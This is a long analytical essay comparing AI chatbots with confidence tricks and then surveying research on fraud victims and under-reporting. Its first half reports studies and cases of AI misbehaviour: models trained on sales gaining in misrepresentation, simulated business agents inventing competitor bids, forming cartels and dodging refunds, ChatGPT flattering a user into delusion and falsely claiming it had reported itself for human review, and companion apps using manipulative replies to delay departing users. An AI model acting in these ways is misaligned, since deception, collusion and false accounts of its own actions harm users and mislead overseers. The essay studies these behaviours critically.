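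This case involved real users, unlike the work of Williams and colleagues, but it is weaker evidence that the ratings caused the problem because OpenAI changed several things at once. There is also no sign that the model singled out susceptible people. The case fits the view that a company can produce manipulation by rewarding approval, though OpenAI noticed the problem and reversed it.

### What models learn from competition

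Companies may care more about sales than about ratings. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the sales task, a model wrote two pitches for a real product listed on Amazon, and twenty simulated customers with different personalities said which they preferred. The researchers then trained the model on the winning pitch, and in one version also trained it to predict the customers' comments. Another LLM checked the results for false or harmful content.

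The table gives the share of messages with each problem before and after training, for the version that also learned from comments.

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign messages | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
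| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten figures rose, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate. One pitch for a watch case praised its "soft and flexible silicone material", but the product description never mentioned silicone.

Most of the changes are small in absolute terms. Llama's 14% relative rise in sales misrepresentation amounts to about three extra pitches in every thousand. El and Zou's abstract pairs it with a 6.3% increase in sales, but that increase came from the version of Llama trained without the comments, in which misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%.

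It is also unclear how much the false claims helped the models win. When Qwen trained on winning pitches alone, it misrepresented products over 50% more often than before but hardly won more customers. The models may have learned a more enthusiastic style that customers liked, with a few invented details as a side effect. Real people preferred the trained Llama's descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the training made the pitches more appealing, but that test did not separate the true descriptions from the false ones.

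The simulated customers also judged a pitch without receiving the product. A real seller who falsely describes a case as silicone faces returns and bad reviews, which might train the habit out again. That check would be weaker for claims that customers can't easily test, such as that a supplement improves memory.

I think this modestly supports the earlier prediction that competition will push lawful firms towards milder versions of the con. The experiment suggests this could happen without a dishonest manager, since the person in charge might ask only for pitches that sell. It does not show whether real firms would notice the false claims and remove them.

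### Models that run a business

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has models run a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The models buy stock, set prices, answer emails and try to make a profit. Nobody trains them to win during the test, so any dishonesty comes from their existing habits, their instructions and the situation.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 told a supplier that it had "a competing distributor quoting lower", according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. The model had invented this distributor, which played a role like a shill's by giving the supplier an apparently independent reason to accept a lower price. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 also fabricated supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Opus 5 finished with a record average balance of $11,182.

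The Harvard Gazette (2026) describes simulations in which agents told customers that defects were normal variation in the product and made up company policies to avoid processing returns. The agents had to pay for the computing they used, so thinking about a complaint cost them money. Their reasoning logs show that they went from deciding on refunds carefully to dismissing most requests. No one had told them to do this, but it saved them money.

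A person who found these emails in a company's files would probably assume fraud. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) examined whether that assumption would be fair by studying 2,583 emails between rival agents. The emails came from the competitive version of the test, which involved 13 models over 20 simulated years. The agents were told to run a profitable business and given no instructions for or against deception. An LLM judge, backed by automatic checks against the simulation's records, classed 12.6% of the emails as misaligned. About 65% of these contained a false factual claim, and about 21% concerned collusion.

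The agents' reasoning was available for 218 of the misaligned emails, and it confirmed a bad intention in only 33, mostly cases of collusion. For the false factual claims, the main judge confirmed intent in none of 131 cases, and two other judges confirmed it in four or five. These counts are minimums, because the researchers saw only summaries of the reasoning. They also found 69 emails that looked innocent, but the agents' reasoning showed knowing misrepresentation.

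Many of the false claims may have come from carelessness. Agents made 137 false statements about past payments, and in 73% of them the agent had looked at its bank ledger within the previous simulated day. The agent could have misread the ledger or deliberately ignored it. One way to tell would be to count how often the errors favoured the sender, since confusion should also produce some errors that cost the sender money.

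The agents kept 57% of their promises to transfer money or goods when the email was misaligned, compared with 32% when it was neutral. Con men also kept small promises, which the convincer depends on. But these results don't show agents keeping a promise in order to set up a larger theft, and more capable models didn't single out weaker ones to exploit. An agent was more likely to send a misaligned email after receiving one from the same rival, which looks more like poor business conduct than a con.

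### Are the rewards too artificial?

All the experiments above were simulations, except El and Zou's test of sales pitches on real people. Researchers chose settings where dishonesty would be an advantage and removed much of what makes it risky. A simulated vending company, for example, has no reputation to lose after the year ends. In one version of its test, Andon Labs also told the model to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, which a model could reasonably read as permission to play ruthlessly.

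This objection rules out using the results to estimate how often real chatbots cheat people. It is weaker against the claim that such rewards can produce manipulation, especially after the GPT-4o update. Companies do want good ratings, sales and time spent with their products, and the experiments were useful because they gave the models those goals without asking for deception. Li and colleagues did not tell their agents to do whatever it took, but still found misaligned emails in every run.

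The models also differ from one another, and an improvement in one may not carry over to the next. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no instances of the deceptive negotiating seen in earlier Claude models, although Opus 4.8 still joined price-fixing cartels and earned less than its predecessors. The deception returned in Fable 5, the model that followed. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 for Opus 4.8.

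Honesty does not always cost money, however. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), six agents ran a coffee supply chain for 90 simulated days. Under pressure to meet financial targets, GPT-6 Astra devised circular trades that would make revenue or profits look larger. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to take part, yet the two models still earned by far the most. The refusal was enough to stop the scheme, which suggests that a business might be safer if its agents ran on more than one model.

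### Can training remove the behaviour?

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, one of which was to mix ordinary safety training into the process. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety training made up 75% of the data. But it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a company that relied on those tests might have thought the remedy had worked.

The researchers also had a second LLM remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped. In the booking setting it stopped the false claims of success, but the model then learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. The second LLM could recognise a lie about a booking more easily than a discouraging question. Spencer had overcome Norfleet's doubts in a similar way. He understood what was bothering Norfleet, whereas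 the model only needed to try many replies and keep those the second LLM didn't remove.

More recent work is more encouraging. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice on a dilemma is quite different from facing one. It also helped to train the models on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents explaining how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

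These findings suggest that teaching a model reasons may work better than correcting one trick at a time. But a model that avoids misconduct in a fictional dilemma may not resist months of rewards for flattery, and the Anthropic experiments did not recreate the conditions in which Williams's model learned to target people. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote more generally that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

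To find out whether its own training has gone wrong, a company would therefore need to test for the pattern that the 2024 experiment produced. It could give a model pairs of conversations that differ only in how dependent or easily led the user seems, and compare the advice. A change of tone for an anxious user might just be considerate, but harmful advice given only to the dependent user would mean that the model had learned to target users who seem vulnerable, whether or not anyone could show intent.

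## Can a long conversation with a chatbot follow the course of a con?

The model that Williams and colleagues trained had no time to build trust, but real users talk to one chatbot for days or weeks. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a recruiter from Cobourg, Ontario, spent nearly three weeks believing that he and ChatGPT had discovered a new kind of mathematics. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) recounts the events with dates. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed the whole exchange of more than a million words over 300 hours, according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025).

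There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI chose Brooks or planned what the chatbot would tell him, so the comparison below is about the form of the conversation. It uses Smith's six stages, then the later steps that Maurer described.

| Stage of the con | In the Brooks conversation | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation work | Brooks opened the chat himself | Absent |
| Approach | Years of ordinary, useful help | Disputed |
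| Build-up | Praise for a new theory of numbers | Present |
| Convincer | Code and codebreaking that seemed to succeed | Present, but no money changed hands |
| The hurrah | A supposed threat to the world's encryption | Present |
| The in-and-in | Talk of a shared project | Disputed |
| Taking the money | A paid upgrade | Disputed |
| Blow-off | The chatbot stayed | Absent |
| Cooling out | Apologies and a false report to OpenAI | Present |

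### Trust that nobody staged

On 6 May, Brooks watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son and later asked ChatGPT about it. He had used the chatbot for years to write emails and find recipes, and had talked to it about the end of his marriage. Milton reports that researchers linked to King's College London think many such episodes start this way: the chatbot helps with everyday tasks, the user comes to trust it, and the trouble begins when the conversation turns personal or philosophical.

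The largest difference from a con is that ChatGPT's advice to Brooks about recipes served no later scheme, whereas Spencer shared a hotel room with Norfleet in order to rob him. ChatGPT had earned Brooks's trust, as Goffman's bookkeeper might have earned his employer's.

### The tale and the convincer

Brooks suggested that numbers might change over time. Within 36 messages of his first question about pi, ChatGPT told him he had "pierced the veil". When he pointed out that he hadn't finished high school, it replied that Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education either.

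Adler measured the flattery by running classifiers, programs that label messages automatically, on one conversation of more than 200 messages. The classifiers labeled 86% of ChatGPT's messages as showing unwavering agreement and 91% as praising Brooks's uniqueness. According to Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, OpenAI had developed these classifiers and made them public. The counts cover only a small part of the exchange, and it is hard to say how unusual they are without the same counts for ordinary conversations.

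OpenAI had already withdrawn its most sycophantic GPT-4o update when Brooks asked about pi. Withdrawing it evidently did not remove the tendency to flatter.

ChatGPT then seemed to prove the theory. It guided Brooks through writing code that he could not understand and that took his laptop hours to run. It told him they were making progress on the knapsack problem, a puzzle about fitting the most valuable items into a limited space, and later that they had broken modern encryption. These apparent successes worked like Norfleet's early $800. They also worked like the fake exchange, because Brooks was checking the theory with materials that ChatGPT had supplied. Norfleet did receive real money, however, whereas a chatbot can announce a discovery without anyone paying the user.

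Brooks looked for outside opinions early on. Four old friends read his screenshots and were enthusiastic. They were sincere, unlike shills, but they had only ChatGPT's account to go on. Google's chatbot, Gemini, told him he would be a modern Einstein if the theory were viable.

### Pressure, and the end of the secrecy

ChatGPT then told Brooks that he had broken encryption that banks and governments relied on, and pressed him to warn the American National Security Agency and the Canadian police. He wrote to them on 15 May. Two days later ChatGPT told him that surveillance by a security agency was "now probable", and he began looking through his curtains before going out. The episode resembles the manufactured emergency Smith described, though no request for money came with it.

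A con man, however, would have given Brooks a reason to keep quiet. ChatGPT told him to contact the police, intelligence agencies and dozens of scientists, any of whom could have told him the theory was nonsense. Furey would never have encouraged Norfleet to write to the real stock exchange. Because ChatGPT's advice risked exposing the false theory, it is fairly good evidence that no plan lay behind the conversation. The advice did little to help Brooks, because hardly anyone replied.

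ChatGPT did weaken the influence of people close to Brooks. When his brother said he seemed manic, it wrote a long message arguing that the brother was mistaken and that Brooks did not need his brother to believe him. Brooks repeatedly asked it whether he was crazy, and it kept replying that he wasn't.

The in-and-in has only a loose counterpart, because a chatbot has no money to put in beside the user's. But ChatGPT treated the theory as joint work and told Brooks that it was closer to sentience in their conversation than it had ever been. Those messages could make the chatbot seem like a partner with something at stake. Stanford researchers who studied harmful chatbot conversations recommend limiting messages in which a chatbot expresses attachment or misrepresents its sentience.

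### The apology and the false report

On 24 May, Brooks asked Gemini about the theory again, this time as a neutral hypothetical in a new chat. Gemini put the chance that the theory was real at close to zero. He relayed messages between the two chatbots for half an hour, until he could no longer believe ChatGPT.

ChatGPT's response resembled cooling out. It apologised, told Brooks he had been right to challenge it and had every reason to be angry, and produced documents with names like "gaslighting log". When he demanded that it report itself to OpenAI, it said that it had, and that the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

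This was false. ChatGPT could not start a human review or know whether an automatic system had flagged the conversation. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years, yet he found the claim so convincing that he asked the company, which confirmed that the chatbot had no such ability.

A false assurance that the company is already investigating could work like the green-goods gangs' fake detective, because a victim who believes it has less reason to complain elsewhere. Brooks complained to OpenAI anyway, and according to Adler, its support staff sent mostly generic replies, including advice about personalisation settings. Milton quotes one reply, however, that acknowledged a "critical failure in the safeguards".

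Like Norfleet, Brooks pursued those he held responsible. He sued OpenAI in November 2025, alleging that it had designed ChatGPT to be addictive and deceptive. OpenAI had not filed a defence by March 2026. It told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

### When the user tries to leave

Con men wanted to get away from the mark as soon as they had his money, whereas a company that sells subscriptions or advertising earns more if the user stays. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, respond to a goodbye. In 200 conversations with each of six apps, they had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye.

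| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, while others said the companion was hurt or hinted at something worth staying for. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose), shows that such replies are avoidable. De Freitas and colleagues could not tell whether the other developers had written the behaviour into their instructions or the models had picked it up in training. The simulated user was also new to each companion, so someone who has used an app for a year might get different replies.

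The researchers tested the replies on 1,161 American adults, who talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. On average, people stayed another 16 seconds after a neutral farewell, 98 seconds after being told there was "one more thing" to say, and 42 seconds after being told that the chatbot existed solely for them. The manipulative replies kept people longer through curiosity or annoyance, not enjoyment. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving.

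An extra 82 seconds is a small effect, and the participants were paid, but the experiment shows that a chatbot can delay someone who has already decided to leave. In a follow-up, the "one more thing" reply worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15. The effect therefore did not seem to depend on much of a relationship, though neither period is long enough to form one.

De Freitas and colleagues also showed farewells to 1,137 other people and asked how they would react. Clingy or coercive replies made people more inclined to stop using the app, but the "one more thing" reply did not. A company that kept whichever replies held users longest would therefore probably settle on a tactic that few users resent.

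### How common are conversations like this?

Brooks became known because his case was extreme. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for milder and more typical cases in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, Claude models rather than people rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or take over personal decisions.

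About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had a severe potential to distort beliefs. Users showed signs of having adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and of having acted out of line with their own values in 0.018%, for example by sending a message the chatbot had drafted and then regretting it. At these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe potential to distort beliefs.

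Rates this low are sensitive to small errors. If the models wrongly gave a severe rating to one harmless conversation in 2,000, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the cases rated severe. The researchers compared the models' ratings with human ones, and over 95% were within one level, but the scale had only four levels. There are also errors in the other direction, because Sharma and colleagues saw each conversation in isolation and missed anyone who realised the harm later and never told Claude.

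The conversations in the study mostly escalated where beliefs were at risk, as Brooks's did. But unlike a con man, who prepares his tale in advance, Claude rarely invented the false story. More often the user proposed an idea, Claude endorsed it, and the user built on the endorsement. Dohnány and colleagues describe a similar feedback loop, in which a chatbot's tendencies and a person's biases reinforce each other while the person grows more isolated. When users handed over moral judgements or decisions, the conversations mostly stayed at the same level, so only one of the three patterns escalates as a con does.

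Hamlin had to search the hotels for a man who was far from his advisers. People far from their advisers may come to a chatbot on their own. In about a quarter of conversations where users relied heavily on Claude, the user had little or no other support.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, users gave more approval than average to those with at least a moderate potential for harm. Conversations in which the user had adopted a false belief also got more approval than average, but users who had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it gave lower ratings. The share of risky conversations in this sample rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the models had changed or a different group of users had started leaving ratings.

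OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, according to Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis*. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people. Many of them might have been ill without ChatGPT, so the figure does not measure the harm ChatGPT causes. Individual cases can be just as hard to interpret. The patient in *You're Not Crazy*, a clinical report on psychosis associated with a chatbot, had also been short of sleep and taking a stimulant.

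The choice of chatbot seems to matter. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reports that Grok and Gemini encouraged the simulated user's delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model tried to calm things down. However, Gemini had finally corrected Brooks's false beliefs.

### Does slow persuasion work?

If a chatbot gains influence simply by talking to someone for long enough, a patient campaign should change people's minds. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third did the same but then had one conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

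The covert campaign moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. On a finer attitude scale, the open conversation had about ten times the effect of the covert campaign. This is strong evidence against the idea that a chatbot can quietly talk ordinary users into anything over a couple of months. It also fits the broader argument in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) that impressive study results have not carried over to real life.

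It is weaker evidence about a con, because the covert chatbot argued against what people already believed, whereas ChatGPT told Brooks something he wanted to hear. Con men did the same, and Furey didn't have to persuade Norfleet to want money. People also hear about economic policy from the news and their families, but nobody except ChatGPT had anything to tell Brooks about his theory. Finally, the covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, so some people may have seen few of its arguments.

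In some ways, the third group's experience was closer to a con than the covert campaign was. The group got eight weeks of ordinary help, then one open attempt at persuasion. But no group got the open attempt without the eight weeks of help, so the experiment cannot show whether familiarity with the chatbot made any difference.

Other experiments suggest that familiarity may not be necessary. The donors in the fundraising study by Hackenburg and colleagues had talked to the AI for only about ten minutes. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. When the researchers told the chatbot to argue for the theory, belief in it rose substantially after one conversation. These participants also reported more trust in AI than those whose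 chatbot had argued against the theory. A later correction reversed the increase in belief.

Brooks, too, was obsessed within 48 hours, and Gemini undid most of the belief in half an hour. The remaining weeks may have mattered mainly because ChatGPT was available to answer each new doubt. That is an inference from one case, but researchers could test it by giving people a false belief, prompting them to question it, and varying whether the chatbot is available when they do. This explanation would also fit the limited effect of the covert campaign, which tried to create a new opinion instead of protecting an existing one.

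### What does the user lose, and who gains?

The closest parallel to the payment in a con came on 8 May, when ChatGPT told Brooks that he would need a paid plan to apply his theory to cryptography. He upgraded at once, for $275 a year according to Milton. Like Norfleet, he paid willingly because of a false story. But he also received a real service at its normal price, and there is no evidence that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to sell upgrades this way. Because the fee is flat, a user who chats for more than ten hours a day may cost the company more than he pays.

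Brooks's other losses were larger, but nobody gained from them. He used up a week of holiday, slept badly, and wrote to strangers in his supposed field of expertise as an "independent cryptography researcher". Joe Alary, another Ontario man whose chatbot encouraged a grand theory, spent more than $25,000 on computing equipment, which went to the suppliers. These harms are serious, but calling them a taking would stretch the word.

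Taking a user's time is closer to taking their money when the company earns money from that time. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertising when De Freitas and colleagues tested them. If such an app uses a manipulative reply to delay a user who is trying to leave, the company gains attention the user had decided not to give. For a subscription, the argument depends on whether the extra time makes the user more likely to renew.

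Many users also benefit. Earlier work by De Freitas and colleagues found that AI companions can reduce loneliness, largely because people feel heard. A commenter on *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy* cites a study in which 3% of the chatbot users interviewed volunteered that the bot had stopped them from attempting suicide. The study used data from late 2021, before ChatGPT, and relied on users' own accounts of the effect. Some people attached to GPT-4o held virtual funerals for their chatbots when OpenAI prepared to replace it.

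A chatbot can give someone years of good help and then three disastrous weeks, as happened to Brooks, whereas a mark gets nothing from a con man except the convincer. Users' own reports are a poor way to weigh the help against the harm, because people who had adopted false beliefs also rated their conversations highly. Researchers could learn more by randomly assigning people to use a companion app or not, following them for a year, and asking both them and their friends and families how they are doing.

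## Who gets conned, and why do victims stay silent?

Allan Brooks complained to OpenAI and then sued it, but most people who lose money to a fraud never report it to any authority. Con men believed their marks stayed silent because they had tried to profit from a crooked scheme and could hardly describe it to the police. Maurer repeated the trade's maxim, "You can't cheat an honest man".

### Can a fraudster cheat an honest person?

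The maxim fits the big con well, because a man who refused to join a supposedly rigged bet kept his money. Law & Liberty's *Homo Sapiens* describes how the roper worked on the victim's "latent dishonesty" until the victim was desperate to take part. Ropers also told Maurer that other con men made excellent marks. A swindler only had to learn his colleague's weakness, usually gambling, and invite him to a fixed game.

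But a gang that offers only crooked bets will take money only from people willing to place one, so its experience can't show how honest people would respond to a different offer. The belief that honest people can't be conned was also comfortable for con men, because it made the victim share the guilt. Even the big con didn't rely on the victim's dishonesty at every stage. Furey's gang drew Norfleet in by planting a wallet for him to find and return.

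Other frauds depend on affection, fear or a sense of duty rather than greed, so decent motives can make people vulnerable. The grandparent scam works on people who would do anything to get a grandchild out of trouble. A fake warning about a locked bank account can catch customers because they take security seriously. *Fraud typologies and victims of fraud* (2009), a review by the criminologist Mark Button with Chris Lewis and Jacki Tapley, describes psychic mailings that threaten the reader's family with bad luck or illness.

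The criminologist Cassandra Cross (2016), in *‘They’re Very Lonely’*, interviewed 21 Canadian volunteers who telephone older fraud victims to support them. The volunteers mostly blamed loneliness, and only a few mentioned greed. One felt worst for people who had paid a scammer posing as their grandson, because "they acted out of love", but was less sorry for victims of lottery fraud. These explanations are second-hand, and a telephone support service may hear more often from lonely people than from others.

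People now use the honest-man claim mainly to blame victims. In a survey for the FINRA Foundation's *Blame and Shame in the Context of Financial Fraud*, 32% of Americans agreed that if you fall victim, "a lot of that is on you". Cross (2013) found in *'Nobody's holding a gun to your head...'* that victims often agree. *Why do fraud victims get blamed?* (2022) proposes that people blame victims because they want to believe the world is just. Blaming victims would also let them feel safe, since they consider themselves neither greedy nor stupid.

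### Why do younger people engage more and older people lose more?

Toomey (2023), in *The Age of Fraud*, surveyed 388 younger Americans (average age 31) and 364 older ones (average age 70) about scams during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Of the younger group, 12% had engaged with a scam, compared with 4% of the older group, which doesn't fit the common picture of a fraud victim as old and confused. Engaging meant clicking a link, giving personal information or paying, so the figures include people who lost nothing.

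Scammers had approached just over half of each group. Toomey reports that, among those approached, 19% of the younger group and 7% of the older group engaged. The younger figure should probably be 22%, because another table in the study gives a smaller number of younger people approached.

The gap came almost entirely from four scams that the survey described. Three involved vaccines, treatments or stimulus payments, and the fourth was a message about a locked bank or other financial account. Of the people who received that message, 6 of the 71 younger people engaged, compared with none of the 107 older people. For all other scams, 4% of the younger group and 3% of the older group had engaged, a difference that could easily be chance.

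Toomey recruited people through online work platforms, where the oldest adults are scarce and the others tend to be healthy and comfortable with computers. Still, the result has some support. Button and colleagues cite an Australian survey in which 9.3% of people aged 16 to 64 had been victims of consumer fraud, compared with 3.9% of those aged 65 and over.

The FBI's figures for 2025 seem to contradict this. ASIS International's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams* reports that people aged 60 and over filed 201,266 complaints and lost $7.7 billion. That is about a fifth of the complaints but 37% of the losses. They lost about $38,500 on average, compared with just under $20,700 for all complaints. People in their thirties and forties lost $4.6 billion, according to AARP's *New FBI Report*.

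Both findings can be true because one is about how many people respond and the other is about how much money is lost. In an invented example, 120 of every 1,000 younger adults answer a scam and 12 of them lose $500 each, while 40 of every 1,000 older adults answer and 6 of them lose $20,000 each. The younger group has twice as many victims, but the older group loses 20 times as much money.

Older figures from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which LexBlog reports, show the same pattern. Among people who reported a fraud, 40% of those in their twenties had lost money, compared with 18% of those aged 70 and over. But the median loss was $400 for people in their twenties and $1,092 for people over 80.

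A few very large losses can also make up most of the total. In Gallup's survey, 56% of scams cost the victim $500 or less, but the average loss was $5,578. The FBI's age gap therefore probably reflects who has a fortune to lose more than who is easiest to fool. People with money may also worry less about fraud, which would make them close to what Hamlin wanted in 1919. The FINRA Foundation's *Confident You Can Detect Financial Fraud?* (2026) found that 23% of investors were concerned about losing money to fraud, compared with 36% of people who didn't invest.

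### What does the mark lose besides money?

Goffman thought a mark was angry about more than the money he lost. In his account, the mark joins the scheme partly for the money and partly to prove that he is shrewd. Each step commits him further to seeing himself as shrewd. He also gives up the excuses that used to protect him, such as never having had a fair chance to get rich. When he loses the money, he has to see himself as "just another easy mark", and he no longer has those excuses.

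One member of the gang, the cooler, may then stay behind to console the mark. The cooler tries to give the mark a new account of himself that he can live with, so that he accepts the loss and goes home quietly. The gang has already befriended the mark, so the cooler has a natural reason to stay.

Goffman found the same methods in offices, hospitals and courtships. A cooler can let someone shout until the anger wears off, or offer a lesser role, as when a rejected lover becomes a friend. He can also stall by suggesting that the loss may not be real, which gives the person time to get used to it. Or the two sides can agree, without saying so, that the victim will leave without a fuss and nobody else will learn that he failed. Goffman thought this helped explain why con men's victims were often willing to keep quiet. A mark who refused to be consoled could "squawk" to the authorities, as Norfleet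 did.

This argument relies on examples rather than interviews or counts. Part of it fits Gallup's later interviews, in which victims often described shame and self-blame regardless of how much they had lost. Toomey's *Rethinking Senior Scams?* also notes that some victims find the humiliation harder to bear than the loss of money.

Goffman's emphasis on shrewdness applies less well to frauds in which the victim isn't trying to prove she is good at business. A woman who sends bail money to someone posing as her grandson may have to give up the belief that she would know her grandson's voice, or that she can still manage her own affairs.

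Her family may draw the same conclusion. One victim told a volunteer in Cross's study that her children would put her in a nursing home if they knew. Another volunteer described sons who took away their mother's banking and blocked her phone calls. A victim in that position may keep quiet to protect her independence as well as her pride.

Friends who joke about fraud can unintentionally discourage victims from speaking up, because someone who has just lost her savings is unlikely to tell people who are laughing about it. In *No laughing matter*, Cross (2015) interviewed 85 older people in Queensland who had received fraudulent emails. Both victims and non-victims joked about the emails, and Cross argues in *Recently published* that the jokes helped people feel different from "real" victims.

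### How much fraud goes unreported?

Estimates of unreported fraud differ widely. *Five Fraud Stats From 2025* says law enforcement agencies believe only 2% to 6.7% of victims report their losses. According to *Capturing Adults' Familiarity With Financial Fraud*, consumers reported losing about $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, but the FTC estimates the true figure could be as high as $196 billion.

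Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) also adjusts reported losses, using what the Federation calls the most conservative estimate of under-reporting. Its updated total for online crime in 2025 is $148.2 billion, about seven times the FBI's total, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The ratio is almost the same for cryptocurrency fraud and AI-enabled fraud, so the Federation seems to have multiplied all the reported losses by the same number.

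Applying a single multiplier to reported losses probably overstates the total. Button and colleagues cite studies in which victims were more likely to report larger losses, so unreported losses should be smaller on average. Gallup avoided this problem by asking victims what they had lost, but a few very large losses could shift its $68 billion estimate considerably.

Survey estimates of how many victims report fraud also differ. PLANADVISER's *One-Third of Financial Fraud Victims Did Not Contact Law Enforcement* describes a survey that implies two-thirds had contacted some law enforcement body, far above Gallup's 7% for federal agencies. Reports to local police may explain part of the difference, and the surveys may also have counted different kinds of fraud.

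Shame explains only some of the silence. ConsumerAffairs reports that victims told Gallup they doubted they would get their money back or didn't know where to report the crime. Their doubt was reasonable, since Gallup found that 66% had recovered nothing. Others never learn they were defrauded, and some expect the police to call it a civil matter.

Some direct evidence links self-blame to silence. Button and colleagues describe a 1996 study in which victims who blamed themselves, even partly, were much less likely to report the fraud. Encouragement from family and friends made reporting more likely. It is unclear how much of the silence comes from shame, partly because ashamed victims may find it easier to tell a pollster that reporting seemed pointless than to admit shame.

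### Why do some victims lose money again?

In Gallup's survey, 24% of adults said they had been scammed at some point in their adult lives, and about four in ten of those victims (10% of all adults) said it had happened more than once. Aspen Institute's *A Pervasive Threat* (2025) found that 10.6% of adults had experienced multiple scams in a single year, so it must have used a broader definition or a very different sample.

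Sucker lists explain part of this. Button and colleagues mention Lillian Lazonby, a British woman who lost £20,000 and whose relatives found more than 10,000 scam letters after her death. Whatever led someone to answer the first letter, such as loneliness or debt, may also persist when the next one arrives.

Some victims never accept that the first scheme was a fraud. Button and colleagues heard of investors whose banks warned them as they were paying, but who decided that the bank was spoiling their chance of a fortune. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, describes investment fraudsters who groom people until they become emotionally attached to the fraud or the fraudster. A victim who heeds a warning then has to give up a relationship as well as an investment.

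Recovery scams target people who know they have lost money. A fake law firm or official offers to get the money back, usually for a fee. The FBI received more than 10,500 complaints about such scams in 2025, with losses of about $1.4 billion, according to ASIS International. In one scheme, fraudsters posed as employees of the FBI's complaint centre.

The average loss works out to about $133,000, more than six times the average for all complaints. Fraudsters may be targeting the people who lost most the first time, or victims may have included the original loss in their complaints. If many did, the $1.4 billion overstates losses from the second fraud.

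A recovery scam resembles Goffman's stalling because it suggests that the loss isn't final. It also offers to repair the victim's picture of himself, since getting his money back would let him believe he was never really a fool. Someone who has hidden the loss has another reason to accept, because he could replace the money before his family found out. He also has nobody to ask whether the law firm exists. This link between silence and repeat victimisation is plausible, but it can't be tested with the complaint figures, which leave out everyone who stayed silent.

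### What could AI change after the loss?

Goffman's argument suggests three possible changes, all of them predictions rather than findings.

Fraudsters could use LLMs to cool out far more people, because sending comforting messages to every victim would cost very little. In the classic con, one man had to stay near an angry mark and risk arrest, and Goffman thought the work was distasteful because the cooler could hardly avoid some guilt. The FBI reports that investment fraudsters already use AI to generate thousands of conversations that look different to each victim. The fraudsters could continue those conversations after the victims pay.

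Overseas scam syndicates would probably gain more from stalling victims than from comforting them. The old gangs wanted to avoid complaints to local police, but a syndicate on another continent has less to fear from one angry person. Its fake support agent could tell the victim every day that the withdrawal is nearly complete. Meanwhile, the victim might pay another fee, and the chance to stop the first transfer would pass. Scam compounds already use frozen accounts and invented charges this way, so far mostly with human staff.

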